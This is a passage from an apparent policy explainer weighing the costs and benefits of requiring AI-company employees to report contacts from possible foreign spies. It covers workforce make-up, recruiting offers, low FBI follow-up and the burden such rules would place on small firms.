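Other companies don't think espionage concerns them. Colin Reed, a former US intelligence analyst, joined the business-software company Salesforce in 2021 to help it manage geopolitical risk. He told the *Financial Times* that executives said they had no interest in geopolitics and were there to sell Salesforce's services. Salesforce declined to comment. His account covers one company several years ago, and executives at AI developers would find it harder to say the same now.

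The make-up of the workforce is a stronger reason for caution. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ many foreign nationals, and much of the world's best AI talent comes from China. A rule that covered every foreign contact would require many of their researchers to report contact with their own families. It would also most affect the employees whom some officials already describe as a security risk, which could make them less willing to report a real threat.

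AI researchers also get an unusual number of genuine job approaches. When Meta was recruiting from OpenAI in 2025, it reportedly offered some people signing bonuses as high as nine figures, according to Wilkins. In that market, a generous offer from a stranger is a weak warning sign. Employees would also resent having to tell their employer about every recruiter. A workable rule would exempt ordinary job offers but cover anyone who asks about the employer's unpublished work, including a recruiter who asks during an interview.

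Companies also see little benefit from passing reports to the government, since the FBI may never reply. This is a reason to expect internal rules to be more common than reports to the FBI, even among firms that take the threat seriously.

Small firms have a better case on cost. INSA cites a 2024 finding by the Commission on the National Defense Strategy that regulation and economic pressure had cut the number of small businesses in the defence industry by 40% over ten years. A rulebook with inspections could have a similar effect on uncleared start-ups unless the government paid for it, as INSA proposes. A short rule that a start-up chose itself would avoid most of that cost.
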